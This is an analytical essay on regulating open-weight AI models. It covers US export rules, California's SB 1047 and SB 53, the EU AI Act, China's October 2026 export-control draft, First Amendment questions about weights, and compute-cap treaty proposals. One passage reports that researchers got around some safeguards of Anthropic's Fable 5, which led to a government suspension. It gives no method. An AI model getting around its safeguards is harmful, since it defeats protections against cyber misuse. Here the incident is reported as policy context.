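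Supporters could reply that this was the bill's purpose, since the developer is the last party able to prevent such copies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for a different reason. He argued that it regulated models by size and cost, and could give the public a false sense of security because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It keeps the 10²⁶ threshold but drops the shutdown duty and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Developers must publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments of those risks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Large developers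 risk fines of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 has no exemption for open models, and making a model available for others to modify or copy counts as deploying it. But little in the law would stop a release. A company can describe the danger accurately, publish the weights anyway, and still comply. The duty to report incidents also works less well for open models, since their developers often can't see how people use them.

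One provision of SB 53 addresses the drifting baseline that Wallace and colleagues warned about. When a developer assesses catastrophic risk, it may disregard information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. The developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing to another company's open model.

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about one-thirtieth of SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so an open model can be strong and still fall outside the law. Other states are following California. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in 2027, and Illinois legislators passed a bill in May 2026 (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*).

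### The European exemption and its limit

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with open models explicitly. Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU ordinarily have four duties:

1. Keep technical documentation for regulators.
2. Give information to businesses that build on the model.
3. Adopt a policy for complying with copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the training data.

The developer of an open-source model is exempt from the first two requirements, and a developer based outside the EU doesn't have to appoint a representative there. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. The developer doesn't have to publish the full description of the training data and how it was prepared, which the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

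The European Commission interprets the licence condition strictly in its July 2025 guidelines. Licences that allow only research, or that restrict companies once they have a certain number of users, don't qualify. Moonshot would therefore probably lose the exemption for Kimi K3 because of its separate agreement for large commercial hosts, even though anyone can download the weights. A small developer that releases everything under a permissive licence, however, has little paperwork.

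The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this of any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold, though a developer can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the line. A model like DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion weights for each token, would cross the line after training on about 45 trillion tokens:

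10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 4.5 × 10¹³

That is about three times as many tokens as DeepSeek used. Above the threshold, developers of open and closed models alike must evaluate the model, test it against attack, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

A duty to prevent theft makes little sense once a model's weights are public. Under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, the commitment to secure the weights therefore ends when the developer publishes them. It also doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one people can already download. The Commission's reasoning here is much the same as that behind the abandoned American rule, under which publication by one developer relieved others of a duty. This is reasonable for theft, but if a government extended it to safety testing, developers could skip tests because a careless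 competitor had already published a more capable model.

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Recalling an open-weight model can stop the developer, and perhaps large hosting sites, from distributing it, but can't remove private copies.

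The Commission therefore has most influence over an open model before its release. It may hear of the model early, because a developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, but the developer doesn't need permission to publish. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues argued that existing rules were not equipped for models that developers can't recall and whose safeguards anyone can remove. The Act's fines now give developers that do business in Europe a strong financial reason to test such models properly, but they are much less of a threat to a company with no European assets.

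### The June 2026 shutdown

American policy became stricter in June 2026, but only for closed models. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department imposed one on Anthropic.

Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of them. On the evening of 12 June the department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government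 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company couldn't immediately check its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone.

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 returned the next day.

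This is the clearest case so far of a government controlling a closed model while leaving open ones alone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's test and write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. If so, the directive temporarily withdrew an ability that people could get from a free download. The government couldn't have withdrawn Kimi K2.7 in the same way, because it had no single supplier to send a letter to.

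Anthropic was defending its own product, and officials saw the danger differently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, reports that David Sacks described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Fable 5 has the abilities of Mythos 5 underneath its safeguards, so the government may also have worried about what else a bypass would unlock, a risk that comparing only the flaws in Amazon's report would miss.

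OpenAI also limited the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. In October the administration still hadn't published its framework for early access, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders couldn't tell which models the framework covered. Early access would be at least as useful for open weights, because the government could prevent a mistake only in the weeks before publication.

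### Whether the shutdown sent users to open models

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that controls on closed models backfire, because customers who lose access overnight will look for a model nobody can switch off. They point out that Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after the directive and advertised it as having no borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. They also report that Chinese open-weight models' share of OpenRouter traffic rose from under 2% in late 2024 to a majority in 2026, with roughly 61% of usage among the top models.

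These facts don't show that the directive caused much of the change. Models take a long time to train, so the directive could have affected the timing and advertising of GLM-5.2 but not its existence. The usage figures cover growth since 2024, and Graylin and Rosenwasser published them on 1 July, less than three weeks after the shutdown began. Low prices and better models probably explain most of that growth. People who lost access to Fable 5 could also switch to another closed model, since Anthropic's older models and OpenAI's models stayed available.

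A better test would compare customers who used Fable 5 with similar customers who didn't. Suppose, for illustration, that open models' share of requests rose from 55% to 61% in the first group during June and from 55% to 59% in the second. The effect of the directive would then be about two percentage points:

(61 − 55) − (59 − 55) = 2

Nobody has published such a comparison. Even an accurate one would miss slower decisions, such as which model a foreign government chooses for its public services, and these decisions could matter more than a few weeks of traffic.

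A narrower version of the charge, about safeguards rather than government controls, has better evidence. For example, Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 after closed models refused to help it investigate a break-in. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and that the company finished in hours what would usually take days. Here a restriction on closed models clearly sent a legitimate user to an open one. Whether users switch presumably depends on how badly they need the blocked function and whether an open model is good enough at it.

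Masnick makes a similar criticism of limits on American open models, and it is probably right, because the best open-weight models are already Chinese. An essay in Just Security adds that such limits probably wouldn't slow China.

### The July dispute over Chinese models

Three weeks after Fable 5 came back, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of running a sophisticated internal platform to distil American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and a place on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) interpreted this as an attempt to protect open development while punishing Chinese companies for distillation. Meanwhile, American companies lobbied against restrictions on open weights in their July letter.

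The administration had been hesitating for some time. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that in 2025 it considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of agencies approved blacklisting DeepSeek, but that in June 2026 the administration was holding off to avoid friction with Beijing. In early August officials were still negotiating over restrictions on the use of Chinese models. Despite the threats, Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July and Kimi K3.1 Pro's in November.

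On 16 November, the government took a firmer step, which concerned chips. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from training models on American chips in other countries' data centres. It requires new licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Data centres and chip exporters must also find out who owns or controls their customers.

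The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports early effects, based on anonymous insiders. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion weights, in November. It missed the date partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, and the chip rule could delay the model into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. This is evidence that distillation matters to at least one leading open developer, though Chinese companies may exaggerate the effects of rules they want Washington to relax.

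If Moonshot's forecast is right, the chip rule could lengthen the capability lag without restricting any published model. Suppose that each major Moonshot release is two months behind the frontier when it appears, and no better open-weight model comes out before the next one. The average lag, measured in Raschka's way, is then:

average lag = lag at release + interval ÷ 2

The average is five months when releases are six months apart and eight months when they are a year apart. Other developers would fill part of the gap, and better methods can make up for some missing hardware. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times as large.

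| Rule | Effect on closed models | Effect on open-weight models | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export rule, January 2025 | Licence needed to send the strongest weights abroad | None once published | Abandoned |
| California SB 1047 | Safety plan, shutdown and liability | Same, including liability for most modified copies | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 | Published reports and risk plans | Same | In force |
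| EU AI Act, ordinary models | Four duties | Two duties, if the licence qualifies | In force |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports | Same, but a recall can't reach private copies | In force, with fines since August |
| US directive, June 2026 | Two models withdrawn | None | Lifted |
| US chip rule, November 2026 | Chinese training made harder | Same | In force |

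### Where export controls can still work

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer loses control of its weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious one, because publishing a model doesn't give anyone the hardware to train its successor. Customer checks at data centres serve the same purpose.

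Rozenshtein considers unpublished weights the clearest fit for export law, since they are the technology itself. But a control on weights doesn't restrict people who use a closed model through a server, because the weights never leave the server. To cover those users, the June directive had to treat access to a model as an export.

It is legally doubtful that existing US export controls cover remote access to a model. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce Department opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 took the view that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it. Officials might argue that access amounts to a transfer because a user can distil a model through its answers. Harvard Law Review counters that, with older software, the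 regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export of its source code, although a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the code from the program.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the directive in June. If courts accept the department's theory, the government will have strong control over closed models and still none over published ones, which would widen the difference in treatment. A writer for Tech Policy Press argues that foreign users of a closed model get access to a capability without possessing the technology. Users of open weights do possess it, yet the rules have not restricted them because nobody can contain a published file.

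Blacklisting a Chinese developer such as Moonshot might do less than officials suggest. The Entity List mainly restricts what people may send to a listed company, so listing Moonshot could cut it off from American chips and software, and might deter American cloud companies from working with it. The effect on someone who only downloads a file Moonshot has posted is much less clear. Treasury sanctions can reach dealings in both directions, but according to Harvard Law Review, the law behind many of them bars controls on "informational materials", and litigants would dispute whether model weights count.

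The Commerce Department could try to narrow the exception for published material so that developers need a licence before publication, while the control could still work. Just Security objects that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, destroying the open access that makes the models valuable. Many people would accept that loss for a model that could help someone start a pandemic. But requiring permission to publish raises a constitutional problem.

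### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

American courts have dealt with a similar dispute. In the 1990s the government required licences to export encryption software, and academics who wanted to publish their programs sued. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

Weights are harder to classify, since people can't read them. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they work mainly as instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, agree that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but think it probably protects the algorithms. Another essay on the legal site Lawfare argues that language models, as models of human expression, are a form of "pure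 speech" and deserve the strongest protection. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* falls in between, denying that a chatbot's answers are ordinary communication between people but accepting that some laws about weights could be unconstitutional.

How precise a restriction must be depends on whether courts treat model weights as protected speech. If weights are fully protected and a law restricts them for what they express, the government has to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. If a court treats weights as mainly functional, a weaker justification is enough. A ban on publishing models that give novices substantial help with biological weapons might survive either test. A ban on all Chinese models would have trouble passing the stricter test because it would cover many harmless models.

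Moonshot probably couldn't claim First Amendment rights, since the Supreme Court has held that foreign organisations operating abroad don't have them, but its American users might be able to. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad, because the law burdened the recipients' rights. An American who wanted to download Kimi K3 could make the same argument, but only if weights count as speech.

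Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that lawmakers should include free-speech protections in any system that licenses weights from the start, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This seems prudent, because a court could otherwise strike down the whole system just when a dangerous model was about to be released.

Film censorship law offers a model for such protections. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and, if they wanted to stop a film, to go to court and bear the burden of proof. An agency that licensed weights could have 30 days to test a model against published thresholds, and have to persuade a judge if it wanted to block the release. But some tests take longer than 30 days, and a judge may hesitate to stop publication on uncertain evidence. The June directive had none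 of these protections. Congress could add them, and Rozenshtein thinks it will have to set meaningful standards and a defined process if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off.

### What a ban would have to forbid

A ban could survive in court and still fail in practice. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether a government could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. The word "ban" covers several different rules:

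| What the law forbids | Who has to comply | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Developers in the country | Foreign developers' models |
| Offering downloads | Hosting sites | Foreign sites and file-sharing networks |
| Running the model for customers | Cloud companies | People with their own machines |
| Using the model at work | Businesses and public agencies | Criminals and foreign users |
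| Keeping a copy | Everyone | Copies that nobody reports |

A government could enforce the middle three fairly well, because hosting sites, cloud companies and large employers are easy to find and have a lot to lose. It would have great difficulty policing private copies. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro is a 2.8-terabyte file. It fits on a single hard disk, and someone with a one-gigabit-per-second home connection could download it in a little over six hours. Running it takes far more equipment than storing it, but that equipment still fits in an office.

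A ban of this kind could therefore stop most American businesses from depending on Chinese models, but it would do very little to keep criminals from using them. Reducing that dependence matters to people who share the concern in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) that Chinese companies give the weights away and sell the products around them. The ban would also take the models away from law-abiding defenders such as Hugging Face.

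Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as a banned model, because people rename models, fine-tune them and distil them into new ones. A law banning Qwen might or might not cover Rio de Janeiro's model. The European Commission has drawn a comparable line in its guidelines, which treat someone who modifies a model as the developer of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. That test works when a company reports its training honestly, but a company that wanted to hide a model's origin would not report it.

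An American ban wouldn't bind other countries. Singapore's national model and one from the United Arab Emirates build on Qwen, and their governments might be unwilling to give up that work at Washington's request. By joining the ban, countries without a frontier developer would exchange one foreign supplier for another, and the June shutdown showed that Washington can cut off access in an evening. Brookings adds that bans invite retaliation and reduce companies' incentive to innovate. It compares bans to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices.

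Some opponents of a ban still want open models regulated. A writer for Tech Policy Press calls a ban a terrible idea but wants developers of open and closed models alike to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring every model to pass tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control before companies may sell it in the United States. This would treat open and closed models more equally than any American rule so far. Moonshot would have a reason to test its models, because it sells access to them as well as publishing the weights. But an American agency couldn't make Moonshot wait for the results before publishing the weights, and only the Chinese government could readily do that.

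## How China controls AI exports while permitting open releases

Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, and their government could stop them. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls on advanced AI and began requiring companies to register some releases in advance, while promising to keep open releases easy. China is therefore one state currently trying to combine openness with control.

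### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

Z.AI kept its flagship model closed in 2024, then switched to open releases after R1 made DeepSeek famous. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.AI, who said that a company can become known by publishing a model and then earn money from paid access. Li also thought that open release was Z.AI's only way into the American market, because customers there wouldn't accept access through a Chinese company's servers.

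Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that fame also helps a start-up find investors and staff. Openness also suits a company that is short of chips, because it can't easily serve millions of customers while training its next model. If it publishes the weights, other people can run the model on their own machines. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power, and that this put it two years behind. Judging by test scores, the lag appears to be months, but DeepSeek is short of computing power either way.

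If chips matter this much, companies with plenty of servers should be more inclined to keep their models closed, and to some extent they are. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, sold the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own servers. According to Cheung and Wang, Chinese media reported a dispute inside Alibaba in January between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who cared more about revenue. But Alibaba resumed publishing its largest models with Qwen 3.8, and now asks outside hosts for a share of what they earn. Publishing weights doesn't seem to drive paying customers away. Sharma cites reports that Moonshot's revenue from paid access tripled after it released Kimi K3, though a better model would presumably have attracted customers anyway.

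### Why the government has allowed it

Open weights help China's chipmakers, who can adapt their hardware and software to a published model without waiting for its developer. They need the help, since by Liang's estimate it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Sharma reports that eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's spring 2026 model running the day it came out.

China also has a diplomatic motive for permitting open releases. In July, 29 countries founded the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which promises to help developing countries with AI. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang cite, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept the technical standards and rules that come with them, which Zhang calls "using technology to carry rules".

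Cheung and Wang also explain how open weights serve national security as Beijing understands it. A ministry, bank or army unit that has the weights can run a model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut off its access. But private licences would give Chinese institutions the same independence.

*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila, proposes five explanations and says several may be true at once. That seems likely, and if so, China could keep permitting open releases even if one motive disappeared. But *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) judged that state support, which had contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open models, might not continue.

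Webster offers several guesses about why the dangers haven't yet outweighed the benefits:

- People often expect the Communist Party to fear dissidents with open models. Webster doubts this, because anyone who wants to reach many people online in China has to pass identity checks and surveillance, with or without AI.
- Hacking worries officials more, but China was already vulnerable to American spies and saboteurs. An attacker also needs skill and computing power, which a better model doesn't supply.
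- Someone might show that a model can help create a new pathogen. Officials could respond by stopping open releases, or they could require developers to keep the relevant knowledge out of the training data.
- China follows the United States, so officials may expect American companies to run into new dangers first and give them time to react.

The last reason gets weaker as the lag shrinks. It also applies better to accidents than to crime, because a closed American model can be safe when only vetted customers use it, even if an equally capable open model is not. A Z.AI engineer told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little, since few people have the computing power to threaten China with them. That argument was more convincing before models of this size could run on a handful of desktop machines.

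### The talks and the speech of July 2026

On 7 July, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had met domestic AI companies to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. A later Reuters story, AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), reports that the companies included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, and that the limits might have covered unreleased models. RANE's *China Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that licensing might cover open as well as closed models. Officials also considered restricting the funding of AI start-ups and making it an offence under the National Security Law to steal or leak AI technology.

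Ten days later, President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that he told the audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Openness was the first of four views he set out. The second called for awareness of risk and for keeping AI secure and controllable, and he ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. Some foreign observers nonetheless concluded that he had settled the matter in favor of openness.

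Webster reads the speech as a sign that the government hasn't decided how to balance development and security. Xi has paired them since at least 2014, and China's main regulation on generative AI gives them equal emphasis. The phrase about open source dates back to a 2017 national AI plan, before large language models existed, so we can infer little about any particular release from its use in 2026. Consistent with Webster's reading, Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights ten days after the speech, so the talks evidently hadn't produced a ban.

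Chinese scholars had meanwhile proposed ways to combine export controls with open releases. At a meeting in May convened by the intellectual-property court of the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested sorting technology into three tiers. Developers would only have to file basic open-source technology with a regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face real export controls. Developers would in principle not publish technology at the core of national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wanted a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone work out how to make biological or chemical weapons.

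### The draft of 16 October

China keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it controls. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the catalogue bans the export of some technologies and restricts the export of many more. On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) published a draft, prepared with the science ministry, that would add 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine.

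The ministries would prohibit 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26, according to the ministry's answers to reporters, which the state broadcaster printed in full (央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026)). Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through the annex item by item and gives the thresholds for models. 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), from a commentary account that the broadcaster runs, describes the rules on data and sensitive uses.

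| What a company wants to export | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| A model trained on "core data", the most sensitive category | Prohibited |
| AI that writes and mutates malicious code | Prohibited |
| Advanced agents built mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure | Prohibited |
| A model trained on "important data", whatever its size | Licence |
| A model with at least 2 trillion weights, or at least 10²⁶ training operations, or a place in the world's top ten | Licence |
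| AI that helps find flaws in software | Licence |
| A new open-source release | Automatic licence |
| A restricted model on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Use of a restricted model through a website, an app or the company's servers | Not covered |
| Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Not covered |

The three thresholds for large models are alternatives, so reaching any one of them is enough. The first to matter for open models will probably be size or ranking. By the usual formula for training computation, a model that uses 50 billion weights for each token would reach 10²⁶ operations only after this many tokens:

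10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 5 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁴

That is 330 trillion tokens, more than twenty times what DeepSeek-V3 trained on. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, already exceeds the size limit. But size is a poor measure of ability. Z.AI says that GLM-5.4, which is well under the limit, matches much larger models. If so, only its ranking or its training data could bring it under the large-model rule.

China's draft rules are more lenient on open releases than Chen proposed. He wanted a security assessment for frontier technology, whereas the ministry promises automatic licences that companies can use almost as soon as they apply. The rules are also more lenient on open releases than on some private deals. A company would ordinarily need a full licence to install a restricted model on one foreign customer's servers, but only an automatic one to publish the same weights to the whole world. Once public,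 the model would be outside the catalogue, and the company could install it anywhere. The Biden administration's abandoned export rule had a similar oddity. An important difference is that China's draft requires a licence for publication itself, even if the licence is easy to get.

### What a company has to do before publishing weights

The catalogue is only a draft, but one duty began on the day of the announcement and lasts until the final version takes effect. Under the terms that 商务部 set, a company now has to:

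1. Decide for itself whether its model uses a technology on the draft list.
2. If so, register on the ministry's website before the export, unless the technology is already public. An export that the company has begun but not finished counts too.
3. Name itself and the recipient, and state the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected price.

The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases by notice. An open-source licence lets foreigners use a model, so releasing weights presumably counts as licensing for use abroad. Two companies have treated it that way. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of some of its models, as Token Runner reports. According to 玉渊谭天, DeepSeek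 had also registered and gone ahead with its release.

Registering isn't the same as getting a licence, and the announcement sets no waiting period. Kimi K3.1 Pro is also over the size limit, and its weights came out on schedule, so if Moonshot registered it, registering can't have caused much delay.

Several things remain unclear. The form calls for a recipient and a destination, but an open release has no particular recipient or destination. The draft refers to the top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export, but a model can rank third on one evaluation and fifteenth on another. A company that builds a new model from published methods, or fine-tunes a public one, might argue that the technology is already public. Two Beijing lawyers who took part in discussions of the draft told 玉渊谭天 that their main interest now was clearer operating instructions.

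The most serious uncertainty is how the draft would classify general-purpose models that can hack. A model that is good at programming can look for software flaws, which would make it restricted, and may also be able to write malicious code, which the draft would prohibit. Exporters can get automatic licences for restricted technology but cannot export prohibited technology. If officials decided that a strong general model was prohibited, they could stop its open release without changing the catalogue. If they apply the prohibition only to tools built for attacks, it will cover very few open models.

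The ministries accepted comments until 15 November, and it is unclear whether they have changed the draft since. They gave no date for a final version, so the registration requirement could last for some time.

### People abroad who depend on the next release

The draft worried people outside China who build on Chinese models. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), thinks a cut-off could hurt the start-ups and research institutes that use these models even more than it hurts the Chinese AI industry. She doesn't expect one now, but argues that Beijing has made clear it could impose one.

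These users would keep the weights they already have, but Sharma argues that they depend on the next release. By Mozilla's measure, the length of task that the best closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months. If an organisation kept its present model for a year, the gap in task length between that model and the best closed models would grow by a factor of about 4.5 (2^(12 ÷ 5.5)).

How much this matters depends on what else people could download. By Raschka's December figures, Amazon's Ergo was 84 days further behind the closed frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Users who lost access to new Chinese models could switch to an American one and give up about three months of progress, as long as American companies kept publishing. They may not, given how often they have changed their minds. Sharma also considers the dependence on Chinese models shallow so far, since a ministry can still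 retrain on an American model next quarter. Developers of South-East Asia's main regional models deliberately use both American and Chinese bases.

Switching gets harder as people build more on one family of models. Cheung and Wang report that Hugging Face hosts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen. Moving one of them to a different base model means repeating the fine-tuning and tests, and engineers who know Qwen's tools have to learn others. Governments other than Beijing can also interfere. In 2025, Malaysia announced a national AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure.

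### Export control and the speed of AGI development

The Chinese draft is good evidence that a state can require a step before publication, because companies complied within a week and open releases continued. The draft is much weaker evidence that a state can combine openness with a slower approach to AGI, because very little in it would slow AI development in China. A company may train a model of any size and use it within China, and may even develop the prohibited technologies as long as it doesn't export them.

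The thresholds also suggest that the ministries care a good deal about China's competitive position. A model needs a licence if it is among the world's ten best, and it can drop out of that group when foreign companies release better ones, even though it would be just as useful to a criminal as before. The ministry also promises to remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced. CSET saw the addition of battery technology in July 2025 as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in it, and the new draft lists AI alongside solar panels. Analysts cited in the state-run Global Times' report *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say one aim is to prevent the outflow of core technologies.

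Safety is also a real motive. The ministry says it wants to keep AI under human control and to keep tools for attacking critical infrastructure away from criminals, and the entry on malicious code fits that purpose. Leaving online services out of the catalogue makes sense for preventing misuse too, since the company can watch its users and cut them off. Officials could also use the registration system for safety by asking for the results of tests on an altered version of the model, as Tse and colleagues recommend, and refusing the automatic licence if the results were bad. At present they require commercial information about who is selling what to whom, for what purpose and at what price.

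If the government did stop the release of frontier weights and nobody else filled the gap, Ergo would be the best open-weight model. An American company that paused for safety work would then have more time before people could download a model as good as its own. But Moonshot and DeepSeek would still have their unpublished models and could keep improving them. The pausing company would be safer from criminals and hobbyists but not from its Chinese competitors, whose progress would be harder for it to see.

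## Limiting AGI development while leaving smaller models open

China's draft would control which models leave the country, but it lets companies train models of any size at home. A size limit would combine control with openness more directly. Anyone could build and publish models below the limit, while governments would restrict or forbid the development of larger ones. Much open research uses fairly small models, so such a rule might slow the race to AGI and still leave many researchers free to share their work.

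### Why the line uses computation

A rule against building dangerous models can set its limit by training compute, which a developer can estimate in advance and an inspector can compare with the available hardware. A model's capabilities would be a better basis, but nobody can reliably predict them before training, and the rule has to apply before the model exists. The EU and California already use compute thresholds, but only to trigger duties such as testing and reporting, and a developer that performs those duties may go ahead.

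A stricter limit is enforceable only if large training runs are hard to hide. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that they are, because very few companies supply the chips and the equipment to make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes a machine needed to produce them, and two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips use.

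Large data centres are also hard to hide. Scher and colleagues consider a site with the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips easy to find from its buildings and power use, and one with 10,000 probably findable. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. A model's weights are much easier to hide, since even Kimi K3.1 Pro fits on a hard disk.

After inspectors find the chips, they still need to determine what the chips are being used for. Training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow cables between chips can prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Inspectors can also measure power use, or repeat some of the work an operator has declared and check that the results match.

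### A draft treaty with numbers

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. They want to prevent superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task) until someone can build it safely, which they think could take decades. They would stop development before it reaches AGI, because an AGI could automate the remaining research.

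MIRI's draft wasn't the first. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had proposed a worldwide moratorium that borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues wrote out a whole agreement, with thresholds that they describe as best guesses:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approval in advance, then monitoring |
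| Over 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Over 10²³ operations of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Forbidden |

The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto its decisions. For a run in the middle band, the developer would have to show its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The coalition could make exceptions for work such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving cars.

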